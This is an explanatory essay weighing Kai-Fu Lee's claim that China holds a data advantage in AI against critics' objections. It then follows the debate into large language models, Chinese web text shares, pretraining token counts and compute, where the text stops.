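# Does China Have a Data Advantage in AI?

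## Kai-Fu Lee's argument that China leads in data

China has more internet users than any other country, and they do an unusually large share of their daily business on their phones. Since about 2017, investors, executives and scholars have argued over whether this gives China a data advantage in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning access to data that lets one country build better AI systems than another. The argument concerns training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its task. A country can store enormous records that nobody can use to train a useful system, so holding more data does not by itself amount to an advantage.

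The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the argument that China has a data advantage in *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, published in September 2018. Critics replied that data helps only with particular tasks and matters less than talent and computing power. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, later reopened the question.

Lee's best-known line compares data to oil. The Wire China quotes him as writing that in an age of AI where data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia." He also told a forum on September 16, 2018 that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia, as Gao and Wu reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018). The comparison spread as "the Saudi Arabia of data", the form that CBBC Focus printed in its interview with him.

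Born in Taiwan, Lee wrote a celebrated dissertation on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Apple, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and ran Google's Chinese business until 2009. He also invested in the field through his venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, which has backed more than 400 companies, according to The Wire China, among them the face-recognition company Megvii, the self-driving company WeRide and the bike-hire company Mobike. Several of the fund's own investors are Chinese government bodies. None of this makes his argument wrong, but Lee had a financial interest in the industry he was describing, including in bike hire, the subject of one of his favourite statistics.

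### How more examples improve a system

Lee's argument depends on how AI worked in 2018, when the dominant method was deep learning. Deep learning uses many layers of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name.

For example, a lender building a credit scorer starts with a file of past loans. Each entry lists what the lender knew about the borrower and is labeled as repaid or defaulted. The scorer is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn the facts about a borrower into an estimated chance of default. During training, a program runs a past loan through the scorer, compares the estimate with the outcome, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly. After millions of these corrections, the lender can use the scorer on new applicants.

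A face recogniser learns in the same way from photographs labelled with names, and a recommender learns from records of what people chose. The recommender is easier to train because its labels are free. As Lee pointed out in *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, internet users label data as they browse by choosing whether to click or buy.

More examples help because many useful patterns are weak. Lee described one in a January 2019 talk, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*: the battery level of an applicant's phone correlates slightly with repayment. Suppose that 3.0 percent of all borrowers default, compared with 3.3 percent of those with nearly empty batteries. In a sample of 1,000 low-battery borrowers, chance alone moves the observed rate by about half a percentage point in either direction,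 which is more than the difference between the two groups. With 100,000 of them, chance moves it by only about a twentieth of a point, so the difference can be detected. A system that can find thousands of such signals, and combinations of them, will predict repayment better than a loan officer who looks at little besides income.

The same arithmetic also complicates Lee's argument, because a hundred times the data gave only ten times the precision. Lee himself said that once a lender has made a million loans, each further loan lowers the default rate "a tiny little bit", though even that is worth having for a company with millions of customers. Lee usually compared amounts of data, and a given ratio of data does not imply the same ratio of product quality.

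In his slides *The Era of AI*, Lee (2020) listed five things that AI needs: massive data, accurate and objective labels, a single domain, computing power and experts. The single domain matters most here. In Lee's example, a system trained to approve loans cannot allocate investments, so his argument is about many narrow systems, each with its own data.

### The premises about technology

Some of Lee's premises are about AI in general rather than any particular country, and the most important of these concerns the history of the field. Lee considered deep learning the only real breakthrough in more than sixty years of AI research, and thought another within ten years was possible but hard to count on. He therefore saw AI as similar to electricity after its discovery, when the work was to apply it to one task after another. He described this as a shift from an era of discovery to an era of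 implementation. *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement* (Barrett, 2018) reports that he told a conference in November 2018 that the race was about who could implement better, "not who can invent better".

Lee argued that plentiful data makes exceptional researchers less important. He made the point most sharply in a December 2017 white paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, which Axios' *New paper* (2017) summarised. They wrote that a very good scientist with plenty of data will beat a "super scientist with a small amount of data". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts" worldwide, but that China had more people among the next hundred thousand and a lot more among a million with basic competence. These were rough estimates for a live audience, but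 they explain why he thought the American lead in elite research mattered less than it seemed to, since implementation needs the larger group.

Lee also describes a feedback loop in which more data makes a better product, which draws more users. Those users produce more data and bring in revenue that pays for more scientists and machines. His slide on the subject bore the slogan "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI". The loop turns a head start into a lasting lead; without it, a rival could wait until it had enough examples. But each company has its own loop, because, as Lee acknowledged, the record of what a person does on a phone belongs to the application that made it. Ten Chinese companies with separate stores of data therefore have ten loops, and it is partly misleading to treat their data as a single national total.

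### The premises about China

The rest of the argument is about one country, and a critic could accept everything above and still reject it.

Lee's argument starts with the number of users in China. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, put the figure in his case at more than 800 million internet users. According to GZERO Media (2017), the 2017 white paper put the number of mobile users in China at three times that of the United States.

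Lee thought the depth of the data mattered as much as the number of users. Chinese apps recorded what people did in parts of life that left little trace online in America, such as lunch, bicycle rides and purchases from street stalls. The white paper claimed that people in China paid for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did, ordered food delivery 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. In his slides, Lee put Chinese mobile payments in 2017 at $18.8 trillion, compared with the country's economic output of $12.9 trillion. Payments can exceed output because they include transfers that add nothing to it.

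The 50-to-one figure covers only mobile payments, but Americans mostly paid by card, which also leaves a record. Lee told CBBC Focus that Tencent and Alibaba, the companies behind China's two big payment apps, had over a hundred times as much data as PayPal, but probably only ten times as much as Mastercard or Visa, which is a fairer comparison. The 300-to-one ratio depends heavily on how few Americans hired bicycles.

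His more considered estimate was much lower than the headline numbers. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a Chinese company might have three to four times as many users as an equivalent American one and three to four times the depth of data on each user, which he multiplied to get a difference of about ten times. From this he concluded that, given equal skill and funding, the Chinese company collects ten times the data "and therefore" builds better AI.

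Lee argued that Chinese companies could collect so much data partly because users did not much mind. In a June 2018 interview, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he said that most Chinese users would trade some privacy for convenience. But by early 2019 he was telling audiences that Chinese consumers had begun to ask for privacy, and he expected China to adopt a weaker version of Europe's data protection law.

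The other part was government policy, which Lee called "techno-utilitarian," meaning that officials let companies try an unproven technology and dealt with the problems afterwards. His example in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI* was the decision to let Alibaba and Tencent move into payments. On this account, the payment data depended on regulators' permission as well as a large population, and regulators could presumably withdraw some of that permission.

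### What Lee predicted and what he conceded

Lee and Triolo called the data lead "insurmountable by other countries" in 2017. Lee's forecasts about AI as a whole varied more. In a September 2018 speech, he expected China to match the United States in AI technology by 2023. A few weeks later, NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* led with the claim that China could pull ahead in as few as two years. Lee told Bloomberg Businessweek that China had already "more or less caught up", and by January 2019 he was telling a Stanford audience that it had taken the lead, according to Snyder (2019), in *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*. In his book, Lee is more cautious, calling the skilful application of AI China's best opportunity to catch up with the United States and "possibly surpass" it.

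Some of this comes from Lee speaking loosely on a book tour, and some from confusing who has the better technology with who makes more use of it. Lee separated the two at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that China had arguably moved ahead in applying AI and making money from it, but that its technology was "still substantially behind".

Lee's forecast in the McKinsey interview is his most useful because it covers each of his four "waves" of AI applications separately.

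| Wave | Examples | Lee's judgement in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Advertising, news feeds | US ahead, Chinese companies catching up |
| Business AI | Banks, insurers, hospitals | US ahead overall, probably for five years or longer |
| Perception AI | Cameras, sensors, face recognition | China will lead |
| Autonomous AI | Vehicles, robots | US ahead in technology; even odds on the eventual winner |

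Data does not give China the lead in every row of this table. In the business row, Lee thought that most Chinese companies had not yet digitised or organised their records, so China was short of the kind of data that banks and insurers needed. (Chinese healthcare was a possible exception.) The white paper also forecast that Baidu, China's main search company, would continue to lag Google, although Tencent would lead Facebook and Alibaba would hold its own against Amazon. Lee's later forecasts were similar. In October 2025, VentureBeat reported that he expected China to dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing, and the United States to keep its lead in research and business use.

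In 2018 Lee also acknowledged American strengths. He said US universities drew talent from the whole world, and he doubted that any country could copy that in less than 30 or 40 years. His largest concession was that the rest of his argument depended on there being no "deep learning 2.0" coming, an assumption he told the Council on Foreign Relations "may very well be wrong". If a new method did make learning dramatically better, he thought the United States would probably lead in it. His forecast was therefore conditional, although people repeated his slogan about Saudi Arabia without the condition.

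### Others who made the case

Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive who was then chief operating officer of Baidu, set out a similar view ten months before Lee's book appeared, in a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017). Lu said that land was the chief means of production in the agricultural era, that labour and equipment were in the industrial era, and that data would become "a primary means of production" in the AI era. He reasoned that no number of engineers can write by hand a program that understands conversation or recognises objects, so the program has to learn from examples.

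Lu put less weight than Lee on the size of China's population and more on policy. He said China's rules made data easier to acquire and use, though only in "certain segments, not on everything". Like Lee, he had a commercial interest in the claim, and he made the same concession about research. He thought groundbreaking work like that done at DeepMind and OpenAI was unlikely to happen in China in the next few years, though he hoped for equivalent Chinese laboratories within five to ten years.

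The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison applied the argument to national security. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay he co-wrote for the Belfer Center around 2020, he called China the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity, data. Much of the evidence is Lee's, including the 50-to-one payments ratio, so the essay shows how far the idea had spread but offers little separate support for it. It does add a survey in which Americans split evenly on whether they would share personal data even for applications that clearly improved public health and safety, while Chinese respondents were willing by five to one.

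Allison and his co-author also kept the condition missing from the slogan. They expected China to have the advantage to the extent that the 2020s turned out to be an era of implementation, and the United States to have it if the decade's most significant advances came from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning.

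## The argument that data is not like oil

Critics began disputing the comparison of data to oil before Lee's book was published, and people who repeat their case often treat three separate objections as one. The first is that China leads in data, but American strength in chips, research and business outweighs that lead. The second is that there is no single lead to measure, because data helps only with the task it fits. The third is that future methods will need fewer recorded examples. A critic can hold all three, but the first two fit together awkwardly, because saying that China has more data assumes that a country's data can sensibly be added up.

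### A real lead that other strengths outweigh

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to weigh data against the other inputs to AI. He built an AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He divided the inputs into four drivers, looked for figures that gave each country's share of the world total, and averaged them within each driver and across the four.

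| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commerce | AI companies; investment in them; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

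Ding therefore agreed with Lee that China was ahead on data, putting its lead at almost four to one. Baidu's Qi Lu thought data mattered most. To test this view, Ding used the index to calculate how much more weight data would need than each of the other drivers for China to match the United States.

If hardware, research and commerce each have a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*, China's total is 20*w* + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5*w* + 124.6. The two are equal when 14.5*w* = 76.1, or *w* is about 5.25. Data would have to make up 5.25 parts in 8.25, or 64 percent, of the total weight. Ding wrote "over four times", which is correct but imprecise. He multiplied the data score by a factor, divided the other scores by the same factor, and found that the factor had to be about 2.29. Because that is more than 2, he concluded that data had to matter more than four times as much as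 each of the others. The exact ratio is 2.29 squared, or about 5.25.

At that weight both countries score 18.6. China's score rises only slightly, from 17, while the United States' score falls from 33, so they tie mainly because the calculation leaves out most of America's strengths.

The data score is the least reliable number in the table. Ding could not find an estimate of the American share of the world's data, so he used mobile users instead. His figures come from a World Bank series that counts subscriptions, which is why it shows 416.7 million for the United States, a country of roughly 323 million people. Subscription counts also don't measure how much people do on their phones, and Lee thought this depth of use was half of China's lead. Ding cited a consultancy's projection that China would hold 30 percent of the world's data by 2030. If China's score rises from 20 to 30 and the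 American score stays the same, the weight data needs for China to reach parity falls to about 3.1, which is still slightly more than half of the total weight.

The index shows how important data would have to be for China to match the United States, but not whether data is that important. Ding called the index a first cut and noted that a survey of AI experts had found no consensus on how much each input mattered. Some of the other scores were also moving quickly in China's favour. Chinese companies received 48 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11.3 percent a year earlier. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* used six categories, including data, instead of four, and also put the United States ahead overall.

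Lee's view gives him a stronger objection to the weighted average than to the scores themselves. In a weighted average, a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of another at a fixed rate, but Lee did not think AI worked like that. He wrote that data becomes decisive "once computing power and engineering talent reach a certain threshold". If he was right, American chips and researchers beyond the threshold add little, which no fixed set of weights can represent. RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020), a commentary on military AI, started from much the same position, that data had replaced elite researchers and faster computers as the key to using AI well.

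In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of Lee's book for Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding rejected his premise that deep learning was a single breakthrough that only had to be applied. They wrote that researchers laid its foundations decades ago and have kept improving it since through small and medium-sized innovations. If so, the threshold keeps rising, and a country with stronger research laboratories continues to benefit from them.

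### Data that serves only its own task

Oil is fungible: one barrel can replace nearly any other. A refinery can turn the same crude into petrol, heating oil or the raw material for plastics. Helen Toner, one of the three reviewers, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019 that data is different, since shopping records help a company predict shopping. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likewise said that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

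Training on another million loan files will improve a credit-scoring model, but those files contain no information about the shape of a tumour or the sound of a submarine. A national total that adds loan files to medical scans and bicycle trips therefore combines data suited to different tasks.

Zwetsloot and colleagues agreed with Lee that China indisputably had much more data, but they doubted that companies could use all of it. They cited insiders at Tencent who had described a struggle to combine data from the company's own departments, for both technical and bureaucratic reasons. They also cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who considered big data overhyped because many problems never have enough examples to train on.

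Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, also disputed the quantity. His *Much Ado About Data* (MacroPolo, 2019) compared data to labour, whose value to an economy depends on workers' skills and mobility as well as their number, and split data into five dimensions. The South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported his verdict on each.

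| Dimension | Ahead | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tied | Chinese apps grow faster at home; American apps reach more people worldwide |
| Depth | China | Phones capture more of what people do offline |
| Quality | United States | Records are more accurate, and more of them are in a consistent digital form |
| Diversity | United States | Users come from more countries, languages and ethnic groups |
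| Access | China | Companies work with city governments and police on camera data |

For quantity, Sheehan compared WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, with Facebook. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. These figures considerably weaken Lee's tenfold estimate, which assumed more users as well as deeper data. Even if WeChat had three to four times as much data on each user, as Lee supposed, it would have only 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as Facebook in total.

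Sheehan argued that data quality matters because a system trained on wrong records learns wrong patterns. If officials have misreported past air pollution, a program that searches those reports for the early signs of a smog emergency will find false ones. Much Chinese data was also on paper, and nobody can train a diagnostic system on thousands of handwritten slips. Lee had conceded something similar about Chinese businesses.

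On diversity, Sheehan noted that a face recogniser trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. But he made a partial exception for Chinese companies' deep records on consumers, who range from the very rich in Shanghai to poor farmers in Guizhou province. Those records might help the companies sell in countries such as Indonesia or India. On access, he cautioned that many Chinese cameras had no AI attached, and many of those that did could not store their footage properly or feed it into a larger system.

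Sheehan offered no measurements and called his verdicts a relatively subjective snapshot, so the tally of two wins each and one tie deserves little weight. The dimensions are more useful for judging one product at a time. A shopping recommender depends mostly on depth, a diagnostic system on quality, and a translation service on diversity. The balance has also shifted somewhat since Sheehan wrote. He thought TikTok, then a recent success for its Chinese owner ByteDance, could widen the reach of Chinese companies, and in September 2021 TikTok announced that it had passed a billion monthly users.

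The gap between holding data and being able to use it matters most in military AI, where American officials worried that China could use commercial data. *Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper by CSET researchers, concluded that this data was unlikely to give China an operational advantage. Military systems need data from the environment in which they will operate, and little of what a commercial system learns applies there. For instance, a vehicle crossing shelled ground gains almost nothing from recordings of city traffic.

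The CSET researchers also proposed a different test, in which the country ahead in each application is the one that first has its data digitally stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. By that test, a small, well-prepared dataset is better than an enormous raw one, and a country can be ahead in one military application and behind in another.

Lee's side can fairly reply that an advantage in specific products is still an advantage. Lee never claimed that loan records would help to steer a missile, so the objection is stronger against his slogan than against his reasoning about narrow systems. The critics also concede much of this. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought foreign companies would struggle to match Chinese ones at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, and expected China to remain strong in face recognition from street cameras. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese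 military who spoke at the same hearing as Toner, said that the value of data depends on the application and that massive data is an advantage in some applications (Air Force Times, 2019).

A company can also spend the profits from a news app on researchers and chips for other projects, even if the app's data doesn't transfer well to them. This seems to be the best argument from Lee's premises to a broad national lead, but it is indirect, and it also applies to American companies with several billion users worldwide.

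The reply cannot justify the jump from commercial advantage to national power. Zwetsloot and colleagues complained that Lee said little about why narrow commercial leads should have the large geopolitical effects his book implies. Graham Allison made the connection in an essay for the Belfer Center, crediting China's size, data collection and national determination with closing the gap on American AI over the previous decade. But he credited the three together, so the essay does not show how much data contributed.

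### Methods that need fewer recorded examples

Both Ding and Sheehan thought data might become less important. Ding's example, which he got from Toner, was robots that learn in simulation. A program models the robot and its surroundings, and the robot attempts its task there many thousands of times, so its makers need far fewer recordings from real machines.

Sheehan's example was AlphaGo Zero, a system that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go. Its predecessor had first been trained on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself, using the results to improve how it evaluated positions and chose moves. DeepMind reported in 2017 that after three days and 4.9 million of these games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so a country with every Go game ever recorded would have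 had no advantage over it.

Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. Nobody has an equivalent simulator for what an office worker in Shenzhen will order for lunch, so a company that wants to predict lunch orders has to record them. The same is true of loan repayments and clicks on news stories. The objection is therefore weakest for the consumer products on which Lee's case was strongest. Sheehan wrote only about what would follow if such methods proved widely applicable.

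*Small Data's Big AI Potential*, a 2021 CSET report, describes five groups of methods that do not need massive datasets. Four are reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error approach behind AlphaGo Zero), artificial data, ways of coping with scarce labels, and Bayesian methods, which build in existing knowledge before training starts. The fifth, transfer learning, complicates the argument that data is not like oil. An engineer takes a system trained on a task with plentiful examples and adapts it to a related task with few. This reduces the data that the new task needs, but it also makes the original data useful for more than its own task, and so a little more like oil. How useful the original data is for the new task depends on how similar the two tasks are.

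Sheehan expected advanced chips and research talent to become more valuable if recorded data lost its value. Ding's index gives a rough idea of the effect. With data excluded, China averages 16 on the other three drivers and the United States averages 42, so the American lead grows from a little under two to one to about two and a half to one.

### Whether Chinese privacy rules are weak

Lee's account also depends on Chinese companies being free to collect whatever data they like. That freedom was never quite settled, and it has shrunk since he wrote. Fortune (2019) broadly agreed with Lee about Chinese consumers' attitude to privacy, but also described young people in Shenzhen who refused services that asked for too much information. One of them could not see why buying a cinema ticket required a phone number and an identity document.

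In a 2017 book that Ding translated in part, researchers from Tencent and a government-linked institute called the opening up of data a "pain point" for Chinese AI. They warned that many applications would be like water without a source unless the government acted, which suggests that they lacked some of the data they needed.

In January 2018 the Chinese government released a national standard on personal information, known as the Personal Information Security Specification. Ding reports that Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, judged its requirements more comprehensive and onerous than those of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Ding took this as a sign that the common view of Chinese privacy protections as lax might no longer be accurate. However, the specification was a recommended standard, which regulators could use as a benchmark but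 which carried no penalties of its own.

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 1, 2021, requires a company to have a person's consent or another legal basis that the law lists. Sensitive information, such as data on faces, finances and movements, needs separate consent. People can refuse personalised marketing. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue. The law also limits the use of camera data, which Sheehan counted among China's strengths. No one may use images collected in public places for public security for any other purpose unless the people in them separately consent.

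Regulators have shown that they will punish a large company. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under this law and two others. The agency said that DiDi had, among other violations, excessively collected 107 million items of passengers' face-recognition data. The case is evidence for both sides, since DiDi had collected the data before anyone stopped it.

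The same law gives people less protection against the state. It applies to government bodies, but it lets them handle personal information to carry out their legal duties, and they need not tell people when doing so would interfere with those duties. No independent court or regulator controls police access to the data. Ding described an agreement in October 2016 under which some of China's largest technology companies would share data with the authorities, and Sheehan described face-recognition companies helping the police track the Uighur minority.

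The phrase "weak privacy rules" blurs the difference between companies' freedom to use personal data and the state's freedom to collect it. A surveillance state can restrict what a shopping app does with its customers' records, and China now does. Lee's argument depends on commercial freedom, because companies build the lending, recommendation and delivery services he had in mind. Unchecked state collection supports a narrower claim about policing and the companies that supply it.

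### The claim in American privacy debates

By 2019, people were citing China's supposed data advantage in debates about American law. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2019) set out the conventional argument that China will build more powerful AI because the United States restrains data collection and China does not. A politician who accepts this argument has a national security reason to vote against any privacy bill, however popular.

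Sacks, by then at the think tank New America, told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of the data advantage was helping to bolster arguments against privacy regulation in the United States. *The Myth of China's Big AI Advantage*, a paper she co-wrote in June 2019, warned that policymakers might avoid privacy legislation for fear that limiting access to data would put the country at a disadvantage.

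Her worry was about the effects of a belief, which can be bad even if the belief is true. Whether this belief is true depends mostly on whether data is fungible. If data worked like oil, every limit on collecting it would reduce the country's AI capability across the board. If data is useful only for the task it fits, a limit would weaken only the systems that do that task. A rule against tracking people from one website to the next would make American advertising systems somewhat worse at predicting purchases, and companies that sell advertising would lose money, but the rule would not affect a system that reads X-rays or guides a drone.

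The argument continued after the debate over Lee's book. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, named data privacy as one of three areas in which industry and national security figures were using the race with China to resist regulation or win state support. Sacks later described the general technique to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* contends that Washington has since gone beyond declining to regulate, and is risking privacy and security by imitating China's centralised approach to data in the name of AI leadership.

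## How large language models changed the debate

Lee and his critics argued mostly about systems that did one job each, such as scoring loans or recommending news. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the debate moved to large language models, which do many jobs and learn from a different kind of data.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training such a model. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage of text, and a program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, as it would for a credit scorer. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. Predicting the next line of a proof or a court judgment takes some grasp of mathematics or law, which is why one model can later help with both.

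Labs take much of this text from public sources. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes one of the most popular, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that a small Californian nonprofit has built since 2008 and gives away free. A lab in Beijing can download it as easily as one in San Francisco. Payment records, such as one showing that someone in Chengdu paid 18 yuan for noodles, are almost useless for training a language model, even by the billion. The number of people who use a country's apps is therefore a poor guide to how good its language models will be.

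Pretraining also weakened the critics' argument that data is useful only for the task it was collected for. A cookery forum and a physics textbook both improve the same general model, so text is more interchangeable than loan files or records of bicycle trips. But the lead Lee had described was in behavioural data, meaning records of what people do, which was of little use for pretraining language models.

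### The case that China was short of text

Some writers, including Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, now argued that China was at a disadvantage in data. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, Roach complained that Lee had left out language models. The complaint is a little unfair, since Lee had said that a new method might upset his forecast and that the United States would probably lead in it. Roach argued that China's censors had narrowed and distorted the text that Chinese models would learn from. He cited the campaign group Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom from limits on online content, compared with an average of 20. He accepted that nobody could measure the effect on models precisely.

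*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs, reported that Chinese researchers thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. The article attributed the lag to hardware, speech rules and dependence on foreign research. Toner, Xiao and Ding had found 17 Chinese models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made chips. In a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave a shorter lag of one and a half to two years, but that figure covered only how long Chinese labs had taken to match OpenAI's GPT-3.

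The most familiar figure for the shortage of Chinese text is that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of the web. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) used it to argue that text had become as serious a limit as hardware. The figure comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites, so a restaurant's three-page site counts as much as an online encyclopedia. *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024), a Chinese survey, gives 1.4 percent as the Chinese share of pages in Common Crawl. This is probably a mislabeled website count, because an audit of Common Crawl by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), put the share at 5.19 percent. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that there are almost as many web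 pages in Chinese as in English.

| Measure | Chinese | English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 1.3% | 49.5% | W3Techs |
| Common Crawl | 5.19% | 45.14% | Zhang and colleagues |
| All web pages (estimate) | 19.04% | 20.08% | OBDILCI |

The second row matters most for a lab that starts from Common Crawl, and in that row English leads Chinese by nearly nine to one. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive has always been biased towards English, so a lab with its own web crawler could probably collect more Chinese text than the archive holds. That text might not be very good, however, since Chinese falls to 2.77 percent of pages on the million most visited sites, according to OBDILCI.

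The audit also found a great deal of junk. Zhang and colleagues sampled the Chinese part of the archive, used a program to find frequently repeated strings of characters, and sorted the strings by subject with the help of web searches. Weighted by how often the strings appeared, pornography, gambling and other junk made up almost 80 percent of the 2026 sample's strings, up from 38 percent a year earlier. These figures probably overstate the share of junk in the text as a whole, because the measure covers only strings of three or more Chinese characters, and most common Chinese words have one or two. Labs can also filter out junk. Five public Chinese datasets with carefully chosen or cleaned sources contained less than 1 percent junk by the same measure, but filtering this heavily leaves a lab with less text.

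Much of what Chinese people write never reaches the open web. According to The Next Web, WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. These apps, which supplied Lee's best statistics, therefore keep a lot of text from most Chinese labs. Old forums and blogs have also gone offline, and labs cannot train on pages that were never archived. Some publishers object too. Huaxia Publishing House, for example, put a notice in a new translation forbidding its use for AI training.

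Government rules looked likely to make the shortage worse. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued draft rules that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls this standard effectively impossible. Ding predicted that officials would soften it, and they did in July 2023, after scholars objected and Baidu lobbied. The final rules require developers to take steps to improve those qualities, not to guarantee them.

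Ding expected control of what models say to be the more lasting burden. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Companies have still released products despite this burden, and regulators registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may now worry less about chatbots, because a forbidden answer reaches one person while a post can reach millions. The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown* adds that critics underestimate models built for industry, such as those that help run factories, which rarely have to discuss sensitive subjects like Taiwan.

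### How Chinese labs found enough text

Chinese labs don't train their models mainly on the Chinese internet, so Roach's argument fails. China's firewall blocks many foreign pages for ordinary users, but it has not kept foreign text out of training sets. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, trained its V3 model on English and Chinese. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) collects figures for the earlier Qwen2.5 and some American models that anyone can download.

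| Model | Developer | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | about 15 trillion |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google (US) | about 12 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba (China) | up to 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 14.8 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 33 trillion |

The table does not establish that Chinese labs have more text than American ones, because the two largest totals belong to newer models. Developers also split text into tokens differently, and the totals don't measure quality. Still, Chinese labs could not have reached these totals if they had been short of text.

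Foreign text helps because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) further trained a small Qwen3 model on reasoning problems in English only, then tested it in 14 languages. On very difficult tasks that it had not seen in training, its score rose by 1.7 percentage points in English and 1.4 in Chinese. Most of the improvement carried over to Chinese, though the gains were small and the model already knew the language.

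*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) found that models transfer reasoning between languages almost intact when it needs no stored knowledge, but have much more difficulty recalling a fact learned in another language. The paper also notes that Chinese made up 0.13 percent of the training text for Meta's Llama 2. *Training Data for Large Language Model* describes the same pattern in ChatGPT, whose training data was more than 90 percent English. ChatGPT could chat fluently in Chinese and recognise Chinese sayings, but it was more likely to answer a question correctly in English. A shortage of Chinese text should therefore harm a model's knowledge of Chinese law or local history more than its mathematics or programming.

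Singer and Sheehan judged that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, put Chinese models at the global frontier. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, puts its newest model about three to six months behind the leaders, because V4 fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests. This estimate comes from one developer, covers only reasoning, and compares V4 only with models that the American companies had already released. Even twice that gap would be much smaller than the two or three years that Chinese researchers described in 2023.

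### Why more text needs more chips

A lab can use extra text only if it has the compute, or computing power, to train on it. Engineers estimate the amount with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. The model's prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

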